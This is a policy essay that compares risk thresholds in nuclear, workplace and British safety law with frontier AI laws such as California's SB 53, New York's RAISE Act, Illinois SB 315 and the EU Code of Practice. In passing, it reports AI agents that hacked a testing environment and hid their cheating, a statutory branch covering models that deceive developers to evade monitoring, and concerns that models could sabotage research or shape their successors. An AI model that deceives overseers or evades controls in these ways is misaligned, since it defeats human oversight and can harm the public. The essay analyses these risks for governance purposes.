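Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a reactor can get a license only if it provides "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has not replaced it with a probability. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's detailed regulations, many of which contain engineering limits. In 1974, for example, regulators set a limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) on the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel during a loss of cooling water. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how the nuclear industry combines such fixed tests, which use worst-case assumptions, with estimates of how likely accidents are.

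The NRC turned to explicit risk goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It published a trial version in 1983 and the final version in 1986, with two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The baselines came from ordinary death statistics: about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, which made the first objective about 5 in 10 million a year. The choice of 0.1% was a judgment that death statistics could not settle, and many in the industry preferred 1%.

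A risk of 5 in 10 million is too small to observe directly, so analysts calculate it in three stages. They estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core, then how likely the containment building is to fail and release radioactive material, and finally how many people the release would harm. They take the inputs from operating records, component tests and expert judgment. Since the last stage depends on the weather and on where people live, the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one damaged core per century.

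The 1986 policy statement that set out the safety goals "was not a regulation", as NRC staff wrote in 2000, so missing a goal is not in itself a violation. The statement influenced the analysis that the NRC uses to decide whether to impose new requirements on existing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued the NRC, and in 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when demanding more. The goals help the NRC judge whether that extra safety is worth having, but they do not define the legal minimum.

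Regulators have good reasons not to make a license depend on such calculations. In a report posted in 2019, the Union of Concerned Scientists compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident, but after recalculation the ratio fell to two. An error that large may be tolerable when engineers compare possible improvements, but it is much less tolerable when the figure decides whether a plant may operate.

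NRC staff listed environmental effects, worker protection and the security of nuclear material (safeguards) among the matters the goals do not address. The 1986 statement also excluded sabotage. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but nobody died of acute radiation exposure, so a goal that counts only prompt deaths would miss most of the damage.

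### Workplaces: "significant risk"

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allows the government to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. For toxic substances, the standards must protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". In 1971 the government limited benzene, a toxic industrial chemical also present in gasoline, to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, averaged over eight hours. It took this limit from the American National Standards Institute, a private body that had adopted it in 1969, before studies firmly linked benzene to leukemia.

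When that link became clear, mostly through evidence from workers with much higher exposures, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applied its general policy on cancer-causing substances, which was to presume that no amount was safe and set the limit as low as was feasible for the industry. In 1978 it cut the benzene limit to 1 ppm. OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million in equipment and spend up to $205 million on first-year operating costs. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

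The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. In the lead opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk at 10 ppm, and it had not tried to show this. Five justices voted against the rule, but only four supported this reading of the statute, so the opinion is a plurality.

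Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling gasoline vapors with 2% benzene would be fatal. Only three justices, including Stevens, joined this part of the opinion. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to OSHA to draw a line between them, adding that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

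OSHA has since used Stevens's nonbinding example, a risk of one in a thousand, as a benchmark for risk over a 45-year working life. The length of that period matters as much as the odds. An industry witness had testified that benzene exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years, that comes to as many as 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the benchmark risk.

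The same part of the opinion put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. Stevens noted that Congress had put the burden on industry in some other toxic-substance laws, but not in this one. OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987, about ten years after its first attempt, this time with a numerical risk estimate. Aviation law puts the burden on the company, since a manufacturer has to show that its design is safe before the FAA certifies it. A legislature that wants AI developers to prove that their models are safe should therefore write that requirement into the statute.

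Once the limit is set, an employer or inspector can check compliance fairly easily by sampling the air. The 1978 rule also had an "action level" of 0.5 ppm, above which employers had to keep monitoring the air and offer medical examinations. Stevens thought that monitoring and medical tests at levels below a limit could show whether the regulator had set it too high.

### Britain: "as low as reasonably practicable"

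Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", so the legislature doesn't have to choose one acceptable level of risk. The courts had already interpreted similar words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a fall of rock and earth killed a miner in a tunnel without supports. Under that ruling, an employer had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

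Regulators later combined this test, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), with two numerical boundaries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the values for the British nuclear industry. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

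In simplified form, an operator in the middle band has to adopt a safety measure unless

C > g × V × ΔN,

where C is its cost, ΔN is the expected number of deaths it would prevent, V is the money value that officials place on preventing a death, and g is the factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Suppose a £1 million safety system would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths and V is £2 million. The benefit is worth £400,000, so the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. The operator would have to install the system if g were 3, but not if it were 2. The Act doesn't fix g, and regulators expect a larger factor where the risk is higher.

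Koessler and colleagues cite critics of this flexibility, who object that ALARP is vague, makes people too averse to risk and stifles innovation. But Britain has enforced the duty through criminal law for decades, partly because an accused employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Inspectors also seldom need the full calculation, since they can compare an employer's precautions with established good practice in its industry.

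### What the numbers depended on

Aviation and nuclear engineers could use data on smaller failures to estimate the likelihood of accidents that had never happened. Pumps, valves and sensors break often enough for engineers to count the failures. In the benzene case, researchers could compare leukemia deaths among exposed workers with the number expected without exposure.

Old data are useful only if the design stays much the same. The FAA lets a manufacturer rely on the service record of an earlier system if it can show that the new system is closely similar. The FAA also expects a new assessment when someone modifies a certified airplane.

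The figures also needed an agreed unit of exposure, such as a flight hour, a reactor-year or a working life. Without one, a company can make a risk look smaller by choosing a shorter period or dividing the risk into more categories. Koessler and colleagues report that US rocket launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million. The total barely changed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. A limit of 30 in a million for all three hazards together would have been three times as strict as the old rules.

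The regulator also had to be able to check the result. The FAA can question a manufacturer's failure rates and refuse a certificate, and the NRC can refuse a license.

Someone still had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

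### What carries over to AI

Koessler and colleagues think that AI regulators can borrow the form of these thresholds, which state a type of harm, a likelihood and a period. They can also divide a risk into steps, as nuclear analysts do. For an attack with a biological weapon, separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps with the idea, the materials, the production and the release, so that no single assessor controls the final figure. But regulators don't yet have a reliable estimate to compare with the threshold, because there is little data from past incidents, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on possible attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, much as the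 NRC uses its safety goals.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same gap two years later, with no relevant historical data for risks such as loss of control over AI. Better incident records would help with some other risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers studying how aviation and nuclear power report and investigate accidents and near misses, so that AI regulators could set up similar systems.

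Some of the arithmetic may not apply to AI even with better data. Two control channels make an airplane much safer only if they fail independently. Two copies of the same AI model have the same flaws, so if one checks the other's work, both may miss the same error. The risk of deliberate misuse is even harder to quantify, because attackers look for weak points and adapt to defenses. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals, so those goals don't show how to put a number on that risk.

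The unit of exposure for AI is also unsettled. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business year, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years and would fall outside that period. The proposed figures are hard to compare with older ones. The AI Futures Project gives a 1% existential risk per month as an example of a ceiling. Converted to an hourly rate, this is about 14,000 times the FAA's figure, and it concerns a far worse event.

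Many AI companies estimate only how much risk a new model adds and avoid stating the total. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies measure the added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If ten successive models each add no more than 5% to the risk of the one before, every comparison may look acceptable, but the last model can carry up to 63% more risk than the model they started from.

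Developers can run an AI model many thousands of times at little cost, which is an advantage over airplanes. If a safeguard passes n independent trials without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. About 30,000 trials without a failure would therefore support a limit of one failure in 10,000, while a limit of one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials. The result holds only for the version tested and for requests like those in the test. Within those limits, a law could put a number on "reliable safeguards" well before anyone could do the same for "acceptable catastrophic risk".

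Someone would still have to choose the acceptable failure rate. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has done this for high-risk AI, and the choice should be made through public deliberation, not by engineers or self-certifying companies. Some uses, such as emergency response, have no accident record or existing consensus to start from, so regulators would have to build agreement on a figure before writing it into a rule.

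## What AI laws fix in numbers and what they leave to "reasonable"

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The laws set numbers for how much compute brings a model under the law, how many casualties make an event a catastrophe, and how many days a company has to report an incident. None of them sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe. They either describe the required level of safety with a word such as "adequate" or let the company decide how safe a model must be.

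### The four laws side by side

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. It differed markedly from SB 53 at first, but the governor had approved it on the condition that it be amended, and by March 2026 the amendment had aligned it with California's law, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, with definitions and thresholds close to those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

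The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models. The state laws are comparable only to its chapter on general-purpose models and to the Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
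| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | As California | As California | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | As California | As California | None |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | As California | As California | "Systemic risk", with no figures |
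| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Much as California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Much as California, plus a yearly independent audit | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risk; protect the model from theft; report serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

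The European compute threshold is a tenth of the American one and has a different legal effect. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of business users. The three states' laws define the models they cover by the compute threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside them whatever it can do. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 will take 10^25 by the end of 2027.

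California's legislators anticipated some of this. The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as well as the original training run. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training, although compute used for inference doesn't count. By January 1, 2027, and each year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must favor definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. The legislature would have to pass any new threshold.

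The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. A developer with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical incidents, but it needs no safety framework, and the section on penalties applies only to large developers. A young company with billions of dollars from investors, no products and a model that it uses only to build better models would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident. Anthropic's federal proposal would also cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

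### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to an incident of the size given in the table. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage, and neither does harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

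Legislators did not base the number 50 on any finding about AI. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a threshold of 100. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used "mass casualties" without a number and set its property threshold at $500 million. The casualty and property thresholds in the current definition are at least roughly consistent with each other. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million, so 50 deaths would equal a loss of just under $700 million.

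These figures define how severe an event must be, but for likelihood the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". California did not set a maximum likelihood for each degree of severity, as aviation regulators do, so a developer that estimates a 1-in-5,000 chance of an attack that kills 60 people must decide for itself whether that risk is material.

### How SB 53 avoids defining "safe"

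A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The law requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but doesn't prescribe what that approach must be.

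In this way the legislature avoided defining adequate protection. Suppose a company promises in its framework that it won't release a model with dangerous biological skills until outside testers have tried and failed for 200 hours to get around the safeguards. If the company releases the model after 120 hours, the attorney general only has to prove the number of hours, and no judge has to decide whether 200 was enough. The company itself has set the measure and the limit, which a rule like "drive at a safe speed" leaves open.

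*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind this design. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need by trusting companies to choose their methods and letting the state check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, since the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

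The European Code of Practice also relies on frameworks that companies write, but it specifies more of their content. A company that signs the safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what its models can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin, although it chooses the criteria for "acceptable" itself. The Code also replaces some of the Act's open wording with numbers. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, they have two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and 15 after other serious harm.

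### The incentive to write an easy framework

SB 53 punishes a company for departing from its own framework, so precise commitments add more legal risk than vague ones, and a careful company lawyer has a reason to take the numbers out. For example, a company could hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations in light of test results".

A company can also loosen a framework it finds inconvenient. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. The text seems to let a company relax a threshold on June 1, release a model under the new threshold on June 10 and publish its reasons at the end of the month. Companies can even change some of the numbers in the law. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that they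 choose.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework required additional safeguards against misbehavior for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A court resolving this disagreement would again have to interpret vague wording, but in a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

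The penalties do little to change the incentive. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU's maximum rate, by contrast, would mean a $600 million fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

The main addition in Illinois is an audit requirement, which addresses a different problem. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with an easy framework should therefore find the audit easy. *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (Center for American Entrepreneurship) objects that, without a trusted framework for evaluation, the audits could be inconsistent or even meaningless. New York removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act during negotiations. SB 53 also dropped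 its audit requirement, which would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

Companies do face some pressure not to write frameworks that are easy to satisfy. The ten subjects require a company to write something about thresholds and outside testing, and anyone can compare its answers with its competitors'. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. According to Ziosi, as California implements the law, it still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. If the state required measurable commitments, as the European Code does, the easiest frameworks would no longer comply.

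### Enforcement so far

California's biggest action against an AI developer relies on much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive.

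OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

The available remedies may explain Bonta's choice of law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework or reporting duties faces only civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek. Members of the public can't sue over these breaches, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes.

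It is also uncertain whether the Hugging Face attack was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining branch of the definition applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their cheating, and the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception, so this branch might well apply. That would depend on whether the increase in risk counted as "material".

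A public nuisance in California must be a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. So although the state has the country's first numerical thresholds for frontier AI, its most important case will probably depend on what was reasonable.

### Reasonable care in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The law's text only weakly supports this. In its opening findings, the legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care," but no section of the law requires them to take it. Two earlier bills that would have imposed a similar duty either failed or had the requirement removed.

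State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which critics considered impossible for a technology that even its makers understand poorly. In August Wiener changed this to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such models from posing "unreasonable risks of causing or materially enabling critical harms", and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of that kind. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model, ten times the maximum in SB 53. For later violations,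 the maximum would have been 30%.

Under the bill, courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a company could have followed a lax protocol perfectly and still lost. Supporters argued that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and that the bill only let the state act on it sooner. Opponents answered that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a new kind of model, so companies would be guessing at their legal duties.

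Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. His main stated objection was that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 still has a compute threshold, but it drops SB 1047's duty of care.

New York made similar changes to its RAISE Act. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill limited developers' responsibility for what other people do with a model to harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's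 activities. This was a stricter test than California's "foreseeable and material". The amended act has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, and its penalties are a tenth of the original ones.

### The Senate's duty of care

The idea returned in September 2026, in talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, but early accounts of the duty differed. According to Stan, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, while according to Reuters, they would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. A company could meet the first version with documents that prove good intentions, but the second would require it to act as a sensible developer would, whatever its intentions.

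The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so a federal "reasonable" standard might have replaced the three states' published frameworks. A company whose model was blocked could have challenged the decision in federal court, giving judges a chance to define the standard case by case.

On September 10 the negotiators seemed close to agreement, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might come as early as the following week. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. In November he said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes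 select committee on AI*), when he will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. The negotiators never published a text, so the duty of care is known only from news reports.

### What the negligence formula requires

American courts have a well-known way to give "reasonable" some content. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbor, struck another ship and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore, and in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of taking the precaution. The owner was negligent if

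B < P × L.

SB 53's property threshold can supply the loss. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a model will cause $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is

0.0001 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000,

and a developer that declined to spend more than that would not be negligent under the formula. At a probability of 1 in 100, the expected loss is

0.01 × $1,000,000,000 = $10,000,000.

The first amount might pay for part of one specialist's salary, and the second for a whole testing team. Both sides in a lawsuit could agree on the law, the size of the harm and the price of every safeguard, and still disagree a hundredfold about what the developer should have spent, because they estimate the probability of the harm differently.

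Strictly speaking, the formula should count only the risk that a precaution removes. If a safeguard lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁, the developer should adopt it when

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

This version is more useful for deciding how fast to proceed. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $30 million in lost sales and has an even chance of catching a flaw that would lead to a $1 billion disaster. If the probability of the disaster is 1% without the extra testing, the month lowers it by half a percentage point. That reduces the expected harm by $5 million, so the developer may skip the month. Reasonable care would require it only if the initial probability were above 6%.

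A billion dollars is also only the minimum that counts as a catastrophe. At the Department of Transportation's value per life, a pandemic that killed a million people would be a loss of $13.7 trillion, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one would justify spending about $1.4 billion. A developer and a regulator who picture different disasters can therefore reach very different answers about how much spending is justified, even if they agree on the probability.

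For AI, the probability is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because there is so little accident data. AI executives' public estimates don't help much. AP reports that Dario Amodei said last year that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". The figure covers the whole technology over an unstated period, and the loss is undefined. A court would need the probability that one model, released with one set of safeguards, would cause a particular kind of harm.

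Each side would hire experts to estimate it, and the developer's own documents would matter a great deal. The disclosure laws support the conduct standard by making companies assess catastrophic risk in writing before anything has gone wrong. They may also discourage frankness, because an engineer who writes "1 in 100" in a risk assessment creates evidence that could be central to a future plaintiff's case.

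Jurors who know a disaster happened tend to think it was likely. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a story about a city deciding whether to pay for flood protection. Of the participants who took the city's position before any flood, 24% thought the precaution was worth its cost. Others had the same information but also learned that a flood had occurred, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. An agency that applies the standard before a release avoids this bias, but it lacks the evidence that an accident provides and may lean towards optimism if every earlier release turned out fine.

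The formula also assumes that the party at fault can pay. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from one that costs $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Should compliance protect a company from lawsuits?

A developer that has followed every rule may still end up in court after an accident, and legislators have to decide how much its compliance should count. Under American negligence law, breaking a safety statute often proves negligence by itself, but obeying one is only evidence of due care, and a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. SB 53 keeps this arrangement by making its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and relieving no one of them, so OpenAI could not defeat Bonta's nuisance claim just by showing that it had complied with the act.

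Developers would prefer a stronger defense, and there are good arguments for one. A company that knows in advance what will protect it can invest in that, and has a strong reason to comply even where fines are small. An agency with technical staff may judge a safeguard better than a jury can, and it does so before an accident can bias anyone's view of the odds. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, discussing the voluntary accord of September 2026, argues that courts will find it easier to tell negligence from a true accident or a blind spot in the best practices of the time if outside auditors have examined a company's procedures. But that argument doesn't require immunity, because it holds even if the audit is only evidence.

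The case against a compliance defense is particularly strong when the company has written the rules it complies with. If following an SB 53 framework gave immunity, a developer could reduce its liability by promising less in its framework. A fixed defense would also become outdated, as a fixed threshold does, because a company could keep relying on tests the law still listed even after everyone in the industry knew they were obsolete.

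A company can follow common industry practice and still fail to take reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm they would have avoided had they received weather reports by radio. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs at fault, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. Under that principle, an AI developer could not excuse a weak framework by showing that other developers' frameworks were equally weak.

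The law on medical devices suggests a middle position, in which the strength of the defense depends on how thoroughly somebody has checked. The US Food and Drug Administration clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to older ones. This review averaged about 20 hours, according to figures the Supreme Court cited, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court allowed patients to sue over such a device. The review for new high-risk devices averaged 1,200 hours, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Court held that this approval blocked most lawsuits under state law. Nobody has to review an SB 53 framework for adequacy, so by this reasoning compliance with one should count for little. A license that an expert agency granted after months of testing might deserve much more weight, provided that the company had disclosed everything it knew.

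State bills have proposed both kinds of protection. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defense in injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, would protect a developer from liability for mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The California version depends on the quality of the certifiers. The Illinois version would protect a merely negligent developer in return for publishing documents, which seems to give the public too little.

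The EU has chosen a rule close to the traditional American one. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. A court must presume that a product is defective if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Meeting those requirements excuses the manufacturer only if the requirements themselves caused the defect.

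A U.S. House Democrat circulated a draft bill in October that would help people harmed by AI systems sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsors one of them.

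## Speed limits written as waiting periods or compute shares

Two kinds of rule from 2026 would directly limit how fast a company may build its next model, which neither the state transparency laws nor a duty of reasonable care does. A waiting period stops a company from using a new model for AI research until a fixed number of days has passed. A compute share reserves most of the company's computing power for work other than AI research. Both give an inspector a number to compare with the company's records, unlike a standard such as "adequate time."

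### Waits of 14 days, 90 days and nine months

In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, each model would build the next without human involvement.

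Amodei would require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of later ones, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the loop and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next.

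Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, safety and security work is exempt, and researchers can keep using the previous model for everything. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

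The AI Futures Project had suggested a much stricter rule in August, under which companies could conduct AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI companies now appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Under the rule, the public would instead normally have a model before its developer could use it to build better ones. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its aims.

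### What the statute would have to define

A waiting period is easy to measure, but a statute would also have to specify when it starts, which models it applies to, and which uses it forbids.

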